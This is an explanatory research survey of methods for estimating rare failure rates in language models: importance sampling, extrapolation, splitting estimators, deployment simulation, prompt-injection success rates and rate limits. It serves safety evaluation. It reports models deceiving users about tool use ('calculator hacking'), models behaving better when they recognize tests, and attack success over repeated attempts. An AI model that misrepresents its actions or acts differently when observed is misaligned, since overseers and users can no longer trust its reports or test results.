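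They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly with α once the rate is below 50%. For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.6, 3% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.8, extending the line predicts a rate of 3 × 10^−5 for the original model, at α = 1, without the tester having to observe the behavior in that model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 HarmBench requests. They took the requests that produced no harmful answer in 100 samples and checked whether the method could be used to predict which of them would produce one in 100,000 samples. The method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling.

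This tests only whether the method ranks requests correctly, so the result would be the same if every estimate of p were ten times too high. The importance-sampling baseline also drew samples directly from the less safe version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights.

The fitting procedure itself could bias the forecast upward. It draws up to 100 samples at each α and stops when it finds no failures, so the lowest rate that can enter the fit at 100 samples is 1%. In the example above, one chance failure in 100 samples at α = 0.8 would be recorded as 1% instead of 0.3%. If the other two points were exact, the forecast would rise to about 2.7 × 10^−4, nine times too high.

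More samples would reduce this error, but they can't correct the extrapolation if the trend bends between the last measured point and α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, and its estimate converges to p as samples increase if the proposal gives every hit a nonzero probability.

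Goodfire, the company where Aranguri works, had earlier used a related technique to find rare failures rather than estimate their rate. This technique exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model instead of blending them. In small models fine-tuned on partly bad medical advice, it made harmful answers to an unrelated prompt 10 to 300 times more common.

### Does building a proposal save anything?

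Most published savings count only the samples drawn after the proposal is ready. Xun and colleagues designed PosteriorBench to also count what it takes to build the proposal. The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behavior that has p between 10^−5 and 10^−1, chosen from their billion labeled responses by Qwen3.5-0.8B. A method must build a sampler whose outputs show the behavior at least 10% of the time, and those outputs should be as close as possible to the ones the original model gives when it shows the behavior.

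Their baseline samples from the original model, keeps the hits and fine-tunes the model on them. None of the earlier training methods they tested was more efficient. With about 500,000 model runs, the baseline had an average divergence KL(P_S‖q_S) of 10 nats, and the best of the other methods had 13.5. These averages include a penalty of about 50 nats for each failed attempt. The only exception was a method that did slightly better in the opposite direction, KL(q_S‖P_S), at its largest budget, by less than one standard error. The earlier methods learn from hits they find during training, and they found few on the rarest tasks.

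Methods that use less compute and change only the prompt or the model's activations stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. The baseline needed about a million runs to match them.

Xun and colleagues then used 960 outputs from each sampler to estimate p. The average error was a factor of about four for the baseline at its largest budget and 20 to 90 for the best prompt-based methods. A 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that, under mild conditions, an accurate estimate takes about e^K/g draws, where K is KL(P_S‖q_S), and that fewer draws will probably give an estimate that is too low. The measured errors were consistent with this. The samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by this rule had a median error of 7%, while the others mostly underestimated p.

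The baseline doesn't save samples when estimating a single p. At its largest budget of about four million runs, it draws three million outputs from the original model to find its training examples. At p = 10^−5, these outputs contain about 30 hits, so counting them gives an error of about 18%, far better than a factor of four. The fine-tuned sampler is useful if the tester wants many new examples of the behavior, or if it also works for other prompts.

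Angell and colleagues' proposals avoid much of this work because each one serves hundreds of requests. Refusals may also be unusually easy. Whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words, so changing only the beginning of an answer can be enough, whereas a swear word or a mention of goblins can come anywhere. When Xun and colleagues adapted the same kind of alteration to their 21 tasks, it reached the 10% hit rate on only 12. Success depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. In a larger set of 108 combinations, the method always worked for swearing and Chinese characters and always failed for goblins and mentions of ChatGPT.

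### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose that half of the original model's hits are of form A and half are of form B, and that half of the proposal's outputs are hits, mostly of form A. The table shows how the number of samples needed rises as the proposal produces form B less often.

| Share of the proposal's hits that are form B | Samples for a 10% error | Chance of seeing no form B in 1,000 samples |
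|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | practically 0% |
| 1% | 4,950 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 49,950 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 499,950 | 95% |
| 0% | no number is enough | 100% |

A tester who sees no form B in 1,000 samples will get an estimate of about half the true p, with an apparent standard error of 3%. She can't detect the error from her sample, because the form A hits all have equal weights. If form B made up 99% of the original model's hits, the estimate would be 100 times too low.

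Liu and colleagues showed this by changing the definition of the behavior after sampling. They generated each method's samples for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused them for a lower threshold, which raised p from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. Importance sampling with Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 × 10^−4, 58% too low, because its proposal rarely produced the milder stories. The weighted ensemble's errors were between 1% and 14%. Samples from a proposal are therefore hard to reuse when a tester changes the definition or the judge.

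Blending the original model with a less safe version by averaging their raw token scores multiplies powers of their probabilities, so the blend rarely produces an output that the less safe version almost never gives. If the original model has a kind of failure that the less safe version lacks, the extrapolation will probably still miss it.

As a partial safeguard, the tester can draw half of the complete outputs from the original model and half from the proposal, and compute the weights for the combined distribution. This distribution gives every output at least half its original probability, so no weight exceeds 2, and the tester needs at most about twice as many samples as with direct sampling. But a kind of failure that the proposal misses will turn up only in the half drawn from the original model, at its original rate.

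### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the original model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Complete outputs | None |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities for the proposal's outputs | A proposal with known probabilities that covers every kind of hit |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuations of partial outputs, plus activations for the best version | A good guide score |
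| Path sampling | Continuations of partial outputs | A score that varies gradually |
| Model interpolation | Raw scores for every possible token at each step | A less safe version and a straight-line trend |

All of these methods also need a judge or score for the finished outputs. Angell and colleagues build their proposals by changing the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights. They suggest that future proposals might need only token scores and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer. Outside testers of a closed model often have neither, so they can only sample directly. A developer can use any of these methods on its own models.

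The tests so far mostly cover short answers. Angell and colleagues studied only single requests to models that don't write out their reasoning first. Their formula for conversations computes the weight as a product over every turn, so mismatches between the proposal and the original would accumulate over an agent's long run, as they do over the tokens of an answer. Xun and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 50 tokens to 2,048 and used a language model to judge two more complicated behaviors. Every method they tested did worse, although the behaviors were not especially rare (p = 2 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−4).

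## How is the probability estimated when the prompt, not the output, is random?

Angell and colleagues' importance sampling keeps the prompt fixed and lets the output vary. Other researchers instead make the model always choose its most probable token, draw prompts at random, and estimate what share of them lead to a given output. Each prompt's p is then practically 0 or 1. On very small models, researchers have estimated shares down to one in a billion, though often with errors of a factor of ten or more. On larger models, they have estimated shares down to about one in 10,000, for behaviors such as arithmetic mistakes and extremely long answers.

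### One token and a known distribution of prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Let M(x) be the token the model picks after prompt x, let D be a distribution of prompts, and let t be the target token. They want to know

q = Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Each p is 0 or 1, so q is both the average p over the prompts and the behavior frequency at any threshold. (In the previous section, q stood for the proposal model.)

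The target tokens are ordinary and harmless. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's post about the paper, presents the task as a simple setting for comparing methods. The center hopes that such methods could eventually help prevent worst-case behavior, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide different goals.

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton used eight prompt distributions in which each token is drawn independently, so a prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One distribution produces strings of unrelated English words, such as "invent School not found from cm an in one to shooting". Others produce hexadecimal characters or text that ends in a colon. Wu and Hilton call independence "a pretty restrictive choice" and expect later work to drop it.

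Direct sampling means drawing prompts from D and counting how many trigger the target token. The next table shows what to expect from 2^16 prompts (65,536), a typical budget in this research, and from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion).

| Share of prompts q | Chance of a trigger among 65,536 prompts | Expected triggers among 4.3 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 48% | 43,000 |
| 10^−7 | 0.65% | 430 |
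| 10^−9 | 0.007% | 4.3 |

For most of this range, a tester with the smaller budget would see no triggers and estimate q as zero. Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 prompts to get reference values, which was feasible only because their models were tiny. The three models have one, two and four layers, and they represent each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Even with that many prompts, the reference value for a token with q = 10^−9 is based on about four triggers, so its relative standard error is 48%.

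### Finding triggers and reweighting them

Wu and Hilton's first family of methods applies importance sampling to prompts. The tester draws prompts from a new distribution that makes triggers more likely, then reweights the samples to estimate q under the original distribution D.

Two methods build the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes the token probabilities separately at each position, using gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts with a random prompt and repeatedly proposes changing one token. It tends to accept changes that raise the target's score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

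Both methods give an estimate of zero if they don't find a trigger. They work well when a prompt that almost triggers the target can lead the search to one that does. If the only trigger were one exact string of 20 tokens, with no sign of progress as the search got closer, the search would almost certainly miss it.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

The second family of methods can estimate the probability even if no sampled prompt triggers the behavior. After the model reads a prompt, its last step computes every token's score from a vector of internal activations, and the model picks the token with the highest score. The tester runs the model on random prompts, fits a probability distribution to the activations or scores, and uses it to calculate how often the target token would score highest.

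Suppose the margin has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, so that a trigger lies six standard deviations above the mean. If the margin is normally distributed, q is about 10^−9. A Student-t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom is close to normal near the center but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives q ≈ 1.8 × 10^−6, about 1,800 times higher. The extrapolated estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed tail.

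Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability without fitting a standard curve to the margin. It splits each activation vector into a part that points toward the target and a remainder, then combines the target part of every vector with the remainder of every vector. This gives about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 prompts, which matches the number of prompts used to compute the reference values.

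These combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent. QLD first rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. For example, the prompts that favor the target most strongly might also favor one of its rivals. QLD would pair the target part of such a prompt with a remainder in which the rival is weak, creating a combination that triggers the target but that no real prompt produces. In practice, QLD overestimates q, most of all for the rarest tokens.

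### Which family won?

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than direct sampling. Parulekar and Liu tested the same methods on the same models and distributions, using 256 target tokens with q between 10^−9 and 10^−5. In their comparison, QLD, an activation extrapolation method, performed best among the earlier methods. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

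The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true value q and an estimate e is

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1

The loss depends only on q/e, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so being wrong by a factor of ten gives the same loss at 10^−9 as at 10^−5. However, an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate e with ae^c + b before scoring it. For each token, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens.

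Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in a real deployment wouldn't have those true probabilities. The adjustment can also hide large errors. If every estimate were 100 times too low, setting a = 100 would correct them all. If a method returned only zeros, b would replace them with the best constant guess. The adjusted score therefore measures how much information the estimates contain, but a tester needs to know whether the estimates are right. She could fit the adjustment to more common tokens, whose q she can measure directly, but she would have to assume that it also holds for much rarer ones.

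Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

L = q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimating q than overestimating it. When ε = 0, setting α = 1.5 penalizes both errors equally, and setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

| Estimate | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
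|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |

An estimate of zero can still dominate the average. With α = 1.5 and Parulekar and Liu's ε of 3.5 × 10^−12, the penalty for estimating zero is about 30 for a token with q = 10^−9 but about 3,400 for one with q = 10^−5. They report that the methods' ranking stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

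### Climbing toward the target in steps

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator that applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations. It works like the version for outputs but uses the target's margin as the score.

The method fits a Student-t distribution to each rescaled component of the activations and draws a population of vectors from it. It discards the vectors with the lowest margins, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their margins fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the margin reaches zero. The estimate of q is the product of the shares of vectors that passed each threshold. Each new vector requires running only the model's last step, which takes much less computation than running a whole prompt but still more than QLD.

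The method's rank depends on the loss. It beat QLD on all three models when scored by squared error in the logarithm of q. With α = 1.5, it beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because it usually overestimates, and this loss penalizes underestimates heavily.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that testers should choose an estimator according to how harmful each kind of error would be, so a cautious safety auditor might prefer QLD. But a tester who fears underestimates could also multiply the new method's estimates by a safety factor. A fairer comparison would allow a safety factor for each method, chosen without knowing the true values.

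Neither method gives dependable estimates for individual tokens. Parulekar and Liu report that the spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so a typical error is a factor of four at the low end and more than 1,000 at the high end. Noise in the reference values accounts for at most about 0.2 of this. The new method's worst underestimates were mostly for the hexadecimal prompts, and Parulekar and Liu attribute them to a poor fit in the tails of the Student-t distribution.

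Activation methods may also count triggers that don't exist, because a sampled vector can have a positive margin even though no actual text would produce it. More computation can't solve this problem, and the tester can't check the triggers by running the prompts, because the method never produces prompts.

### A faster search still has to reach the target

Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to make MHIS faster in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*. Each proposed change to a prompt normally requires running the model forward and backward to compute gradients. Their version first applies a quick gradient-based test and runs the model only on proposals that pass it. In tests on 350 reference probabilities, this cut running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy, and also saved time on the two-layer and four-layer models.

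On GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than current ones, both the original and the faster version gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect the estimates were too low because, with q around 10^−9 and 65,536 model runs, the search rarely reaches a trigger. A saving of one sixth would hardly help. Earlier tests of MHIS used models with at most four layers, and GPT-2 has at least 12, so the result is a reason for caution about applying MHIS to larger models.

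### Math problems with interchangeable parts

Two other papers from 2026 study larger models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gets an easy math problem wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. The researchers took nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and replaced names and numbers with slots. They filled the slots in different ways to make about 100,000 versions of each problem, and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

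Each trial sampled K answers from the model, with K between 4 and 24, and took a majority vote. Voting removes most one-off mistakes and leaves those that a particular version of a problem causes repeatedly. A few slot values caused most of these failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sweetening coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions with a ratio involving one cup of water, where the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons.

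Kim, Gu and colleagues use this concentration to build a sampling distribution with the cross-entropy method. They start with equal probabilities for every value in each slot, sample versions, and shift probability toward the values found in failures. After ten rounds, they mix the resulting distribution with the original one and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. The mixing limits the importance weights.

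The largest gain was on one problem with Gemini at K = 16, where the method needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling for the same precision. For the same model and problem, the gain was only a factor of 2.8 at K = 8 and 1.1 at K = 4. Across all models and problems with measurable gains, the median was a factor of about 4.6 at the largest K and about 2 at the smallest. These figures may be slightly optimistic because they use the best combination of settings for each level of precision, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

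The method distinguishes between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, so all three were more than 99.9% accurate but well short of 99.999%. When Kim, Gu and colleagues found no failures in a million trials, they could only put an upper bound of 0.00053% on the rate.

### Whole answers from commercial models

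*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single target token with a property of the complete answer. It studies answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely. Its method, RareTrap, only needs to send prompts and read answers, so it also works on commercial models.

To get a distribution of prompts with known probabilities, the method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 positions in the vector space of a small "surrogate" model. It then replaces each position with the surrogate's nearest token, and these 40 tokens form the prompt. The prompts need not be grammatical or meaningful.

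RareTrap estimates q by multilevel splitting, with the answer's length or repetitiveness as the score. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it began with 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap altered the random numbers behind those prompts to create 900 new ones, keeping only changes whose answers were still that long. The longest tenth of this group reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next group reached 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

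q ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^−4

This took 3,700 answers. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced about one answer of the required length. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match it. The actual reduction in answers needed is smaller because the samples are not independent, since the altered prompts resemble the prompts they came from.

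The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so the user would have received no text. These two commercial models answered with their providers' default random sampling, so their estimates average over outputs as well as prompts.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases. In each, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events. Rare-event methods were unnecessary for many of the models. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behavior.

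With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the share of prompts that led to overlong answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. (The paper's text gives 0.39% as the lowest share, but its table includes the 0.13%.) The results also depend strongly on the prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave overlong answers to 0.93% of these prompts but to 54.5% of prompts built with the model itself as the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

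### From random prompts to harmful advice

Harmful advice differs from Wu and Hilton's events in both the output and the prompts. Their events occur when a target token has the highest score, and the margin shows how close the token came when it doesn't. Harmful advice can take many forms over hundreds of tokens, so a tester needs a judge to recognize it and some measure of how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. Real requests are also grammatical and about a recognizable topic, unlike Wu and Hilton's prompts. Pernice and Aranguri draw this contrast between Wu and Hilton's tests and their own, which used full answers to natural harmful requests.

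Each newer paper closes part of the gap. RareTrap measures whole answers from large models, but it measures their length and repetition, which are easy to compute and increase gradually. A judge's verdict on harm might stay at zero for every prompt in the first sample, leaving the method no higher-scoring prompts to build on. The math problems are meaningful text, but they vary only in a few slots, and each has a known correct answer. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their evidence comes only from tiny models, single tokens and prompts whose tokens are drawn independently.

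Parulekar and Liu also suggest that their estimates could serve as the elicitation probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Their method would have to be modified, because those forecasts use the probability that a given query produces the behavior, whereas the method estimates the share of random prompts that produce it.

The problem can stay well-defined with more natural prompts. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the prompt distribution D could be the output distribution of a generative model. A language model instructed to write user requests would produce readable prompts and give the exact probability of each one, which importance sampling needs. The tester could then search for harmful cases among plausible requests and weight them correctly. The estimate would apply to the requests this model writes, which may differ from those users send.

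## Do test results carry over to real use?

An estimate of p applies to the queries and conditions it was measured under. In real use, p can differ because users ask different things, attackers change their approach after each failure, or the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Developers have begun to measure these differences by forecasting how a new model will behave and checking the forecast after release. For behaviors that occur in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 chatbot answers, the best-documented method is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. It doesn't cover behaviors that are much rarer or attackers who adapt.

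### When users ask different things

Suppose 99% of queries each have a 10^−6 probability of producing a failure, and the other 1%, on riskier subjects, each have a probability of 10^−2. In a million queries, the 990,000 ordinary ones produce about one failure and the 10,000 riskier ones produce about 100. The riskier queries account for 99% of the failures, so the total depends almost entirely on how common they are.

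| Share of riskier queries | Failures per million queries | Part due to riskier queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 91% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |
| 5% | 501 | 99.8% |

A test set that leaves out the riskier queries, however large, gives a failure rate 100 times too low. The 3/N bound doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the mix of queries in the test. If a new feature raised the share of riskier queries from 1% to 5%, failures would rise fivefold with no change in the model. Jones and colleagues assume an unchanged mix in their forecasts. They note that using queries from a beta test can reduce the mismatch, but not if usage changes over time.

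A tester who can tell the two groups apart can sample them separately and weight the results by each group's share. To see 100 failures, she would need about 10,000 riskier queries instead of nearly a million from the ordinary mix. But her estimate would depend on the share of riskier queries she assumed. If she assumed 1% and the true share was 3%, her estimate would be about a third of the true rate.

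### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can test a new model on the mix of queries its users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next answer. A language model then grades the answers for each kind of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it.

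Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use, in about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The data did not include business accounts, API traffic or conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

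| Kind of misbehavior | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across all the releases, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2.

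A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no more accurate on average. Eleven kinds had rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI calls these the most important to estimate correctly. Deployment Simulation was more accurate for eight of them. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the simple assumption is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 when a rate changes that much.

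The method did better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused misbehavior in the past. Across three releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the usual test. Its estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were also more accurate in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues consider the GPT-5.4 result unconfirmed because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

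The forecasts and the measured rates rely on the same grader, so comparing them can't reveal errors that the grader makes consistently. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would add 10 per 100,000 to both figures, and the forecast would look more accurate than it was.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations. The model and the queries then matched real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulation, such as tools that responded differently. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Taking the messages from conversations with the previous model instead added the effect of changing queries, and this shifted the estimates by at most a factor of about 2.5.

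Queries therefore changed the rates only moderately between two releases of one product. Older queries from a different setting gave somewhat larger errors, averaging a factor of 2.44 for 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat estimates are still useful to outside researchers, who can't see a company's private data. Williams and colleagues warn that neither result shows how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Users also wrote the replayed messages to an older model, so the messages don't show how users would respond to the new one.

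OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehavior must be more common than that to be found, because an audit may overlook a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. A behavior with a rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They chose this rate as the threshold so that even with ten new kinds of misbehavior, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

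A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. To catch such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in the two-group example. This wouldn't find failures that only new kinds of query can trigger.

### Attackers who adapt

Replayed conversations also can't show what an attacker would try next. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that p stays the same after each failure, but an attacker who learns from refusals can raise it. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% if p stays at 0.1%, but about 70% if p starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.1 after each failure.

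Recent measurements come mostly from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from a July 2026 benchmark of such attacks, broken down by number of attempts.

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
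| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

If every attempt against Opus 5 had the same 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time. The measured rate was 2.0%, which suggests that some of the benchmark's scenarios are easier to attack than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

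Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker and the setting. In the benchmark above, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 0.5% of single attempts. In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, according to VentureBeat's account of the model's system card. Adaptation probably explains part of this 14-fold difference, but the tasks differed too.

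The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, hidden instructions had success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol did slightly worse than the other two in these tests, but better in Schneier's figures. The article adds that these percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

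The success rate of an attack can be much higher over many attempts than on a single one. In a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

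### What limits repeated attempts in use?

A test can allow 200 attempts, but a real service might intervene much earlier, for example with a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. In the Opus 4.5 test, a cap of ten attempts instead of 100 would have cut the success rate from 63% to 34%, but a cap that resets every day only slows an attacker down.

Bans depend on how often the service detects failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of a success before the ban is

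p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 50% if the service detects one failed attempt in 1,000, 9% if it detects one in 100, and 1% if it detects one in ten. Monitoring for repeated, similar requests can raise the detection rate, because a series of attempts is more suspicious than any one of them. The calculation assumes that a banned attacker can't return under another account and that detection doesn't get harder as the attacker adapts. A stricter monitor will also ban more legitimate users.

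Measurements of how well rate limits and bans work are hard to find, but system cards report the effect of automated safeguards that screen what a model reads or does. For Opus 4.8 in the coding environment, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, they cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and settings differ, but the relative effect should be smaller after many attempts, because an attacker whose success rate per attempt falls by a factor of 3.4 needs only about 3.4 times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and making 200 attempts can offset much of the reduction.

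Limits on accounts are less effective against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. One malicious web page can reach many users' agents, and each agent's visit is a separate attempt. These limits also don't reduce failures in ordinary use, where a million users may each ask a question once.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 could tell the difference, using real conversations, simulated ones and six groups of conventional tests. In one measurement, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. In two others, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, once for remarks about being tested for alignment and once, more broadly, for remarks about how its behavior was being overseen.

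| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning about being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The separate copy labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and all three rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made most of the conventional tests recognizable.

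These figures measure how often the model could recognize a test, but not how much recognizing it changed the model's behavior. Suppose that GPT-5.2 never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, and that recognized tests are otherwise like the rest. If it recognizes a test only when it mentions being tested in its reasoning, an alignment test would understate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of at most 1.4. If it recognizes every test that the separate copy identified, the factor would be at least 90. The first figure could be too low because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The second could be too high because the copy was asked to judge whether it was seeing a test.

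Realistic conditions are harder to create for agents, which read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared simulated runs with real ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had only basic information, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

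### Scenarios written by a model

Some behaviors are too rare or too new to appear in past conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that creates tests for a behavior the researcher describes. One model works out what the behavior would look like and writes scenarios meant to bring it about. It then plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The tool's main result, the "elicitation rate", is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

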